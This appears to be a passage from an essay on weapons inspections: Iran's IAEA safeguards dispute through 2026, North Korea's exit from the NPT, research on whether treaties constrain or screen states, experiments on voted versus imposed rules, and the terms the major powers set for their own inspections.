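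Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking him to report on Iran's uranium stock and on the restored Council resolutions. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Tehran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, so Iran lost little by ending it.

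### The strikes of 2026

In early February 2026 the IAEA asked Iran to let it inspect a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. Iran answered that the site had been illegally attacked, and that normal safeguards were now "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, the second on 26 February.

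Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The inspectors stopped work again, and by early June they had returned only to the Russian-built power plant at Bushehr. The United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that month, and Grossi predicted that inspectors would eventually reach the enrichment sites under it (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Fighting resumed within weeks, and Iran accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum.

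On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech introducing the resolution for the United States and its European allies, said that the Board had delayed this step for more than a year to give Iran time to change course. Iran had given no access to any nuclear facility over the summer.

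### How attack affects cooperation

Iran relies heavily on the argument that attacks have made some inspections physically dangerous. The danger is a fair reason to delay a visit to a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain the whole pattern. Thirteen declared facilities were undamaged in the June 2025 attacks. Iran could also have filed written reports on its material, but the agency has received none except for Bushehr. Inspectors worked at Bushehr in June 2026 even though it was not especially safe. Iran had reported several attacks on the site that March and April, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The plant holds none of the enriched uranium that inspectors are trying to locate, and Iran needs the IAEA's equipment to verify spent fuel before moving it into a new store.

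Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to inspection than rubble. The IAEA believes that over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site. An inspector who confirmed this in the normal course of the job would also be telling the governments on the Board, including the American one, what the bombing had missed. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, carries the accusation that Western governments want the damaged sites inspected so that they can plan better strikes. An accurate report would be enough for that, without any espionage. Coe and Vaynman described the same transparency–security trade-off in Iraq, but Iran faces it under an inspection agreement it signed freely in the 1970s.

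Iran also uses access for inspectors as leverage. Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic settlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After two bombing campaigns, doubt about the uranium is one of the few advantages Iran has left.

The attacks weakened the case for treaty membership inside Iran too. The IAEA's member states had declared decades earlier that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, but Israel and the United States bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. An Iranian member of parliament complained that the treaty had achieved nothing for the country and had helped its enemies operate there. The war strengthened the arguments of such critics, who had already opposed inspections.

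Earlier cases suggest that an attack need not end inspections. Iraq kept admitting IAEA inspectors after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, while secretly building a weapons programme. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Syria let the agency visit the site once, in 2008, and then refused to let it return. Neither country was left with a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium that would have given the attackers a reason to strike again.

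### Iran's legal position in 2026

In 2006 Iran argued that the Council's orders were unlawful, though Russia and China had voted for them. All three now say that the orders no longer exist. They hold that the European governments had no right to restore them through snapback, so Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. China's ambassador told the Council on 27 October 2026 that it should therefore stop considering the file. Eleven members had voted to hold that meeting. Russia and China voted against but could not veto it because the vote was procedural. If the majority is right, Iran is defying a binding order; otherwise it has only its treaty duties left, and the question is whether it is meeting them.

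In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), insisted that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations and was simply unable to perform them. He cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on obligations that have become impossible, and Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 61 requires that something indispensable to the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and a temporary impossibility merely suspends the duty while it lasts. This could excuse Iran from allowing a visit to a buried centrifuge hall, but not from submitting a written report or allowing inspection of an intact research reactor. Article 62 is narrower than its name suggests, and courts have been very reluctant to apply it. Najafi's claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 law, which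 ordered a suspension until other governments met political conditions.

Najafi had a stronger argument when he pointed out that the IAEA had stopped the inspections first by withdrawing its staff. But Grossi told the Council in October that inspectors had been available to return for many months. Najafi also said that the agency had never found that Iran diverted "even one gram", and that a finding of non-compliance needs evidence of a breach. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* explains that states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance with safeguards, so the need for such evidence is arguable. Still, Iran's own agreement lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, and a state cannot meet that standard by keeping inspectors away from the material.

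In 2006 Iran distinguished between its treaty duties, which it honoured, and Council orders, which it rejected. Twenty years later, attacks had led it to claim an exception from the treaty duties as well, so its current conduct no longer follows that distinction.

As of late November 2026, Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA had no access beyond Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency proposed gradual measures on 13 November. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Members of parliament have drafted at least ten bills to leave the treaty. The head of parliament's national security commission said the commission would pass one quickly if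 the leadership decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry says Iran will observe its treaty obligations as long as it remains a member (Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*).

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA chemists analysed samples from the plant at Yongbyon and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. When the agency asked for a special inspection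 of them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had caught within months the kind of false declaration they had missed for years in Iraq, but they still could not enter the two sites.

The Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors lived near Yongbyon and monitored the freeze for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the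 treaty immediately.

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council responded with Resolution 1718, under Chapter VII, which ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and give the IAEA access to people, documents and facilities. On paper, this was more access than North Korea had agreed to in its old safeguards agreement, before it withdrew its consent.

No inspector ever entered North Korea under that order. Inspectors did return in July 2007, but under a separate deal in which North Korea again shut its reactor in exchange for fuel. They could monitor little beyond the shutdown. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors for the last time. It has since carried out five more nuclear tests. The IAEA monitors its programme from outside the country, and in June 2025 Grossi described continuing "clear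 violations" of the Council's resolutions, as UN News reported.

### What changed along with the legal source

In both countries, consent to inspections usually came with material benefits. Iran's best period of access began on the day in January 2016 when most sanctions ended, and North Korea admitted inspectors in 1994 and 2007 in exchange for fuel. These cases therefore do not establish that consent alone works where orders fail, since we cannot know how much access either government would have given without those benefits.

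A few moments are more informative because fewer things changed at once. When the Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, Iran stopped implementing the Additional Protocol before the UN had imposed any sanctions over its nuclear programme. The referral alone seems to have led Iran to reduce inspectors' access. But Iran had threatened to do this, and under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, it had already been moving away from its agreement with the Europeans. Outside observers could not have told whether Iran was angry at a referral it considered illegitimate or was retaliating deliberately.

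The years after May 2018 are better evidence for agreed inspections. The United States took away most of what Iran had been promised, yet Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol for almost three years. It broke the limits on enrichment well before it restricted the inspectors. Hurd would expect a state acting only from immediate self-interest to stop sooner. But Iran also hoped that European governments would make up some of its losses, and later that Americans would elect a different president. North Korea, which had less to hope for in 2002, expelled the inspectors within weeks of losing its fuel shipments.

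Neither country ever gave inspectors wider access simply because the Council ordered it. This finding is limited, because the orders supported the sanctions that helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal. They also lacked the military threat behind the orders to Iraq, which had just lost a war in 1991 and faced an invasion in 2002. The sanctions depended on Council members that later became unwilling to apply them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. In 2026 Russia and China vetoed a similar panel for Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

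## Does consent cause compliance, or do willing states consent?

Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol for almost three years after the United States left the 2015 deal. Supporters of agreed inspections could cite this as evidence that consent binds governments. But it may instead reflect a selection effect. If governments mostly sign what they already mean to do, the same willingness explains both the signature and the later compliance.

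Suppose 100 states can join a treaty banning a weapon. Eighty have no interest in the weapon and join, while the other twenty want it and stay out. Every member complies and every outsider builds the weapon, so compliance is 100 per cent among members and zero among the rest, yet the treaty has changed no state's conduct. Now suppose ten of the twenty join because the treaty reassures them about their neighbours, and they keep their word. Compliance is still 100 per cent among members and zero among the rest, but the treaty has changed the conduct of ten states. An observer could tell these two situations apart only by knowing what the members would have done without the treaty.

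The compliance record of imposed inspections has the opposite bias, because the Security Council sends inspectors only to states it already distrusts. If it ordered them into the original twenty outsiders and five gave up the weapon, compliance would be 25 per cent under the imposed regime and 100 per cent under the treaty, even though the order would have changed the behaviour of five states and the treaty would have changed none. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which sick people choose to take the drug and healthy people choose not to. Comparing the two groups' health afterwards would reveal very little about the drug.

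Comparing Iraq in the 1990s, when inspections were imposed on it, with an ordinary member of the IAEA makes consent look more powerful than it may be, because states that agree to inspections may already be more willing to comply. Comparing a country with itself removes part of this bias, and Iraq had been no more candid with the inspectors it agreed to earlier than with those imposed on it.

### Shallow treaties

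Governments also choose what their treaties demand. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this point against the Chayeses and other scholars who thought that help and discussion secure compliance better than punishment does. They accepted that states generally keep their treaties and that other states seldom punish those that don't, but they objected to the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary.

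They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't judge the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also considers how hard the pieces were.

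For treaties, the equivalent of musical difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which they measure in practice by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with two states that could each lower a tariff of 100 per cent. Each state gains most if it cheats while the other keeps its word, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the promised cut gets larger. Fear of retaliation keeps both honest. In their numerical example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore agree only to small cuts, and their compliance with those cuts will look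 excellent.

Downs and colleagues drew several examples from Cold War arms control. The interim agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The treaties signed near the end of the Cold War went much deeper, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent without any special provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts would have to be measured against the behaviour of the Soviet political system, which no longer existed. This reply is more convincing for START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

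They also describe the Washington Naval Treaty, a demanding agreement with little enforcement that the main naval powers signed in 1922. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came to nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Vague drafting explains some of the disputes over Pacific fortifications, but not the false figures for the size of ships.

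The inspection record fits this argument fairly well. Most members of the IAEA have never had a weapons programme, so keeping their safeguards agreements requires little change from them. South Africa had dismantled its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even the destruction of the American chemical stockpile was partly under way before a treaty required it, because Congress had ordered most of it in 1985. Libya and Syria gave up their weapons less willingly, under heavier pressure and less completely. India is a partial exception, since it gave up its mustard agent without any comparable threat.

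Downs and colleagues show that high compliance with undemanding treaties is poor evidence that consent affects compliance, but they do not show that consent has no effect. They expect the most effective punishment to come from individual states, for example through trade measures or their own courts, so enforcement need not come from a body like the Security Council. The parties to an agreed regime can arrange for such punishment in advance.

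### Constraining or screening

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of signing concerns Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept the article commit not to restrict payments for trade and similar current transactions. The IMF neither directly rewards states for accepting nor directly punishes them for refusing, so they consent fairly freely. Some governments accepted decades before others, which gives researchers a comparison group.

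Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar non-signatories. She thought that signing put a government's reputation at stake, which deterred it from breaking its word later. Von Stein reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the years observed and non-signatories in about 76 per cent. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF had urged members to remove their restrictions before signing.

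Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as a country's growth or its reserves of foreign currency. von Stein worried about things they cannot, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. In simplified form, her model has one equation for signing and another for restricting payments:

$$z^*=\theta+w\gamma+\mu \qquad\qquad y^*=\alpha+x\beta+\varepsilon$$

Here z* is a state's underlying tendency to sign and y* its tendency to restrict. The terms w and x stand for measured characteristics, γ and β for their effects, θ and α for baseline tendencies, and μ and ε for everything unmeasured. If μ and ε are negatively correlated, the unmeasured qualities that lead a state to sign also lead it to restrict less, and an ordinary regression wrongly attributes their effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories,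 and allowed μ and ε to be correlated. The correlation was −0.53 among signatories, which is strong evidence of selection, and −0.34 among non-signatories, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

With this correction, signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year of open payments, but the effect almost disappeared after that. She calculated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that the ordinary method attributes to the treaty, and concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to put off governments that don't mean to comply, so markets can use signing to identify those that do.

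Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise will sign only if it thinks it can comply, and the same expectation will discourage it from reneging when circumstances change. They add that some of the improvement before signature may be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to sign has reason to prepare.

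Their statistical criticism is more damaging. Von Stein had included a variable that marked every year after a state signed. Only signatories can have such years, so the variable predicts signatory status almost perfectly, and Simmons and Hopkins show that her method cannot then produce reliable estimates. They also reran her model without the correction for hidden selection. For states that had restricted payments in the past year, the estimated effect rose from about 10 points to about 14, so selection explained only about four points of the difference from Simmons's original result. Most of the rest came from other technical choices, especially how each model allowed for the passage of time.

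Simmons and Hopkins then used matching. For 66 signatories, they looked for non-signatories with the same four-year record of restrictions and similar economies, trade policies and political systems. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the following year. The margins of error are wide, and the 95 per cent interval for the first estimate just includes zero. The interval for the second runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

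Matching cannot correct for hidden differences between states, as they acknowledge, though they tried to capture a government's political will through measures such as its openness to foreign capital. Their method also seems to have left out many of the states that prepared most thoroughly before signing, where von Stein's selection effect should be strongest. In one version of the matched sample, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent in the four years before they signed. The estimate for the year of signature has a further weakness, because the IMF generally did not let a state sign while it still had restrictions.

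Signing seems likely to improve compliance by 10 to 25 points in the short term. It is unclear whether the effect lasts, and that matters more for inspections, which often go on for decades. Even Simmons's original figure is only about half of the raw 50-point difference between signatories and non-signatories, so both sides agree that much of signatories' good record has other causes.

The effect may also be smaller for weapons. Banks and traders notice quickly when a government blocks payments, but a government with a hidden laboratory can break its promise for years before its reputation suffers. Screening works only if joining is a burden for a state that means to cheat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor screen when Iraq joined, and the Additional Protocol is probably a better one because it exposes more.

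### Voting on a rule in the laboratory

Experimenters can randomly assign rules to people, which nobody can do with treaties and states. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) recruited 276 Brown University undergraduates and divided them into groups of four. In each round, computers anonymously paired the members of each group, and each player chose whether to cooperate. The table shows a player's earnings in points, with fifty points worth one dollar.

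| Player's own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, original game | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

In the original game, a player always earns more by defecting. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The fine makes cooperation worthwhile, but only for a player who is about 94 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate too. The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If not, it randomly imposed the fine or left it out. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided, then played ten more rounds.

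The researchers therefore knew how every student had voted, even in groups where the votes did not count. They could compare students who wanted the same rule but got it in different ways, a comparison missing from the record of states. These are the shares of students who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| Student's own vote | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer |
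|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Part of the 22-point difference in the bottom row is a selection effect, because groups that chose the fine contained more students who favoured it. But among supporters alone the difference was 24 points, which selection cannot explain. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared groups that voted the fine in with groups that voted it down. Cooperation differed by 55 points, of which they attributed 36 to the fine itself, 4 to selection and 14 to the group's choice of the fine. The extra cooperation among supporters lasted until the end of the experiment, although the estimates for some single rounds are imprecise.

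Students who had voted against the fine behaved almost identically in the first round whether their group or the computer had decided. Those whose group had decided then cooperated more for a few rounds, perhaps because they were meeting more cooperative partners, before the difference faded. Only 17 opponents were in groups that chose the fine, but the result suggests that taking part in a decision does little to make those who lose the vote cooperate. Iraq's duty to obey the Security Council rested on a general promise to accept other states' decisions, so its position was closer to that of an outvoted student than to that of a student who supported the fine.

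### Where voting makes a difference

In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) developed a method that does not require knowing how people under an imposed rule would have voted. It weights the results from groups that voted so that supporters and opponents count in proportion to their numbers in the whole population. Applied to the data from Brown, the method put the effect of choosing the fine at 13.3 points (p = 0.04). This finding is credible but not overwhelming, and the p-value rose to 0.07 when they dropped the sessions in which some students had received extra information about the vote.

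They then ran a different experiment with 216 students at the University of York in England and found no significant effect of voting. The students had twenty minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and could browse the internet instead. They were paid either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, as decided by a vote in a group of three or by the computer. Payment per answer roughly doubled the output of students who had no vote, from 21 correct answers to 41. Voting for it added an estimated 3.5 answers, too few to distinguish from chance. A simple comparison of the two kinds of group would have shown a statistically significant gain of 6.8 answers, mostly because students who were good at adding had voted for payment per answer.

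The two experiments may have produced different results because the players depended on each other in only one of them. At Brown, a student who obeyed the rule lost heavily if the partner did not, so a vote for the fine could reassure everyone that others meant to cooperate. At York, each student's pay depended only on that student's own work, so no one needed this reassurance. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) supports this explanation. In its experiment, players decided how much to contribute to a common project under a severe penalty, a mild one or none. Under the mild penalty, players could still earn more by being selfish. This penalty failed when the experimenters imposed it but worked much better when players chose it themselves. Voting for the penalty made people expect others to contribute, and people who expected this tended to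 contribute too.

Inspection treaties resemble the mild penalty in Tyran and Feld's experiment, since the treaties' punishments rarely outweigh what a determined cheat could gain. But the 2010 Brown study lists that experiment among those that could not rule out selection. Groups that adopt a mild penalty may contain more people who would have contributed anyway.

If voting works through reassurance, consent should help most where rivals restrain themselves together. Argentina and Brazil, which inspected each other's nuclear plants, were roughly in that position. Consent should add less when one state disarms alone, because its reward does not depend on whether its neighbours keep the same rule. Iraq after 1991 was closer to the students at York, although its reward for compliance was much less certain.

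### Control as a sign of distrust

Imposition might also reduce compliance by offending people who would otherwise have cooperated. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using pairs of students in Zurich. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to the other, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum. When the minimum was ten points, agents gave an average of about 23 if the principal didn't impose it and about 17 if the principal did. When it was twenty, imposing it raised the average, because it forced selfish agents to give more.

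Agents reacted much less badly when the experimenters set the minimum for everyone and the principal had no choice. They seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the restriction. This is a reason to expect that states would resent routine inspections, which every state with a similar plant receives, less than inspections ordered for one state by governments that suspect it. Thomas Franck's argument that rules need coherence leads to the same expectation.

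In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported weaker results from four repetitions of the treatments with low and medium minimums. They again found hidden costs of control, but these were mostly small and usually did not cancel out the benefits. Inspectors who would otherwise see nothing may therefore gain from imposing inspections, even if this causes some resentment.

### Public opinion and fair procedure

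Survey experiments test whether people think better of an international body when it follows a fair procedure. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) varied how they described seven international organisations to people in four countries. Descriptions of good procedure and of good results both raised people's belief in an organisation's legitimacy. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies. The experiment measured opinions, and nobody in it had to obey a decision that went against them.

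Work on domestic politics suggests that this omission matters. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on whether people accept official decisions. Fair procedures made people slightly more likely to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. If governments respond similarly, a fair hearing might have made Iraq's complaints less persuasive to others without making Saddam much more willing to open his files.

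### From students to governments

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest applying their results to small settings such as villages and firms. Governments face much higher stakes than the students in the experiment, who each earned about $25 in little more than half an hour and did not risk losing a war or being overthrown. A strong fear of attack could easily outweigh an effect of 14 points.

Cheating was also impossible to hide in the experiments, because the computer recorded every defection and applied the fine automatically. Weapons inspectors need the inspected state to volunteer information, and none of these experiments measured whether people who had chosen a rule were more willing to confess to breaking it.

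Other differences could make laboratory results understate the effect of consent. When a computer imposed a rule at random, the students had no one to resent, whereas Iraq's inspectors were sent by a Security Council whose most powerful members had just bombed the country. Falk and Kosfeld's agents did react to another person's distrust, but that person could do nothing to them afterwards.

A government is also made up of many people, and those who carry out an agreement may have had no part in making it. The students at Brown began playing under the fine right after voting, while a treaty may outlast the government that signed it, as Syria's has.

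## How the large powers have accepted inspection of themselves

The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council order against themselves, so international weapons inspectors have worked in these countries only by agreement. The three governments' conduct under those agreements is the best evidence of what kind of inspection they will obey. But governments this strong rarely have to sign anything they dislike, so the evidence mostly covers inspections they were willing to accept. The terms they insisted on are therefore as informative as their later compliance.

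### Voluntary offers to the IAEA

In 1967 the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty stalled over safeguards. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries would have to admit IAEA inspectors, while their American competitors would not. They feared extra costs and the loss of commercial secrets. That December President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking others to accept safeguards it would refuse, and offered to open all its nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance, to the agency. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, wrote in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the American offer was critical to winning over Germany and Japan.

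Under the American offer, the government lists the plants it is willing to open to inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. Inspectors cannot uncover a forbidden bomb in a country that may lawfully own nuclear weapons, and the country's agreement lets it take material back out of safeguards. The agency therefore chooses very few plants and spends most of its money elsewhere. When it does choose one, it considers whether inspectors could learn to use new equipment or methods there.

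The Additional Protocol raised the same question in the 1990s. States without nuclear weapons urged the United States, the protocol's strongest advocate, to accept the new rules itself. The United States agreed but added two provisions. Article 1.b rules out access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places and information associated with them. Article 1.c lets the United States limit what inspectors see on the same grounds. Other states may do this only for safety, to protect commercial secrets, or to withhold information that could help others build weapons.

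The State Department's analysis of the protocol, which Powell sent to the president with his letter, says that the United States has "sole discretion" to decide when the exclusion applies. Although undeclared material is a violation for a state such as Iran, the analysis says that the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at civilian sites, and that "the Agency knows and accepts that this will be the case".

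*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) describes what each state accepted. The last column comes from a yearly survey by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

| State | Information it must report | Access for inspectors under the protocol | Plants under IAEA safeguards, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model text, subject to the exclusion | As in the model text, subject to the exclusion | One store |
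| United Kingdom | Mainly work involving states without nuclear weapons | Limited | One enrichment plant, two stores |
| France | Mainly work involving states without nuclear weapons | Limited | One enrichment, one reprocessing and one fuel plant |
| Russia | Mainly work involving states without nuclear weapons | None | One store |
| China | Mainly work involving states without nuclear weapons | None | One enrichment plant, one power reactor |

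China brought its protocol into force in March 2002, almost seven years before the United States did. It could move quickly partly because it had left out all the articles on access and the duty to describe the buildings at its nuclear sites. Uribe and colleagues point out that much of what China and Russia report also reaches the IAEA from their trading partners. Their reports can still be useful as a check, because a partner hiding a purchase may not know what the seller has reported.

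The American protocol promises far more access than China's. But Uribe and colleagues note that Washington can invoke the exclusion without giving a reason, and could in theory use it to block access entirely. China never promised that access, so it has fewer commitments to break. In practice the United States still exposes more, since its officials have to prepare declarations for many civilian laboratories and decide site by site what to withhold.

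The United States has been careful to describe its acceptance of inspections as a favour, and Congress wrote into law, at *22 USC 8101*, that applying the protocol is "completely voluntary". Iraq's foreign minister described the return of inspectors similarly in 2002, but the American claim was legally correct. Signing the protocol was also useful to the United States. Powell told senators that the American signature in 1998 was a significant factor in many other states' early decisions to accept the protocol, and 61 had signed by March 2002. He had an interest in saying so, but the industrial states had asked for the same gesture in 1967, which makes his claim more plausible. By accepting inspection, a powerful state can evidently persuade others to accept it too, even if the inspectors see little that matters.

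### American law and the chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state special status of this kind, and it forbids reservations to its articles. But the US Senate, at the insistence of Senator Jesse Helms, attached 28 conditions when it approved the convention in 1997. Congress put several of them into an implementing law the next year.

The most far-reaching provision is section 6727 of *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the part of the US Code that contains the law. It lets the President "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This covers both routine and challenge inspections, and the convention itself gives no government such a right.

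Under a separate section, if an owner refuses to let challenge inspectors in, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, "based upon probable cause", which names the place and the things to be searched. A judge might well find that another government's suspicion does not amount to probable cause. This obstacle is easier to defend than the president's veto, because the convention lets a member take account of its constitutional rules on searches, and the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches.

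Section 6724 provides that no sample from an American site may go "to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". OPCW inspectors can analyse samples on site, but to settle a dispute they would normally send them to accredited laboratories in more than one country. The United States has its own accredited laboratories, so samples could still be analysed there, but the result would then come from chemists in the accused country and would be unlikely to satisfy an accuser. Chayes wrote in 2006 that this condition had caused a major problem.

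Other provisions are milder. An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not go along, presumably so that companies need not fear that the visit will double as an environmental or safety inspection. Inspectors may not look at research, patent, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. But the law also makes it an offence to obstruct an authorised inspection, which helps inspectors when a company is reluctant.

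Chayes reports that by 2006 no US president had used the power to refuse a challenge inspection. The power remains untested, since no member is known to have requested such an inspection anywhere. She describes early American conduct as obstructive, with late reports and disputes with inspectors over how to tag and weigh munitions. Relations had improved considerably by the time she wrote, but she says Russia and South Korea had by then copied some of the American behaviour. Her account draws largely on an unpublished thesis, and Russia, which had its own tradition of secrecy, may have used the American example more as an excuse than as a model.

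Russia admitted OPCW inspectors to its chemical weapons destruction plants for some fifteen years, until it had eliminated the largest declared stockpile in the world. It was less open to inspection of a suspected crime. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in Siberia in 2020, Russia invited OPCW experts to help with its inquiries, but the two sides could not agree on terms and the visit never took place.

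China has a very large chemical industry and, by its government's account, has hosted several hundred OPCW inspections. Some of these concern shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The convention requires Japan to destroy them, so China is the injured party at those sites and has every reason to want inspectors present. The routine inspections of Chinese industry are better evidence that China accepts inspection, though they take place at plants it has declared.

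### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. By 2001 they had a draft under which states would declare their main biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit a few declared sites each year and could investigate accusations about other sites. The host would keep considerable control over what the inspectors saw.

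On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said that it would do little to expose cheating, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. He also said that it would put the secrets of American biodefence programmes and of drug and biotechnology companies at risk. The negotiations collapsed without American support.

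Mahley found the inspections both too weak and too intrusive. These objections are compatible if a visitor to a laboratory can learn much about its methods without learning what its owners intend. That would be another case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because no level of access would suit both sides.

The commercial argument looks weaker. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had worked on biological arms control for decades, told Chayes that research facilities would have been exempt and that a drug already in production has commercial protection. His reply is stronger for patented products than for manufacturing methods, which companies often keep secret instead of patenting. Russian officials had also toured plants belonging to the American company Pfizer in 1994, under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States to settle doubts about the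 Soviet germ weapons programme, and the American drug industry later lobbied against the protocol.

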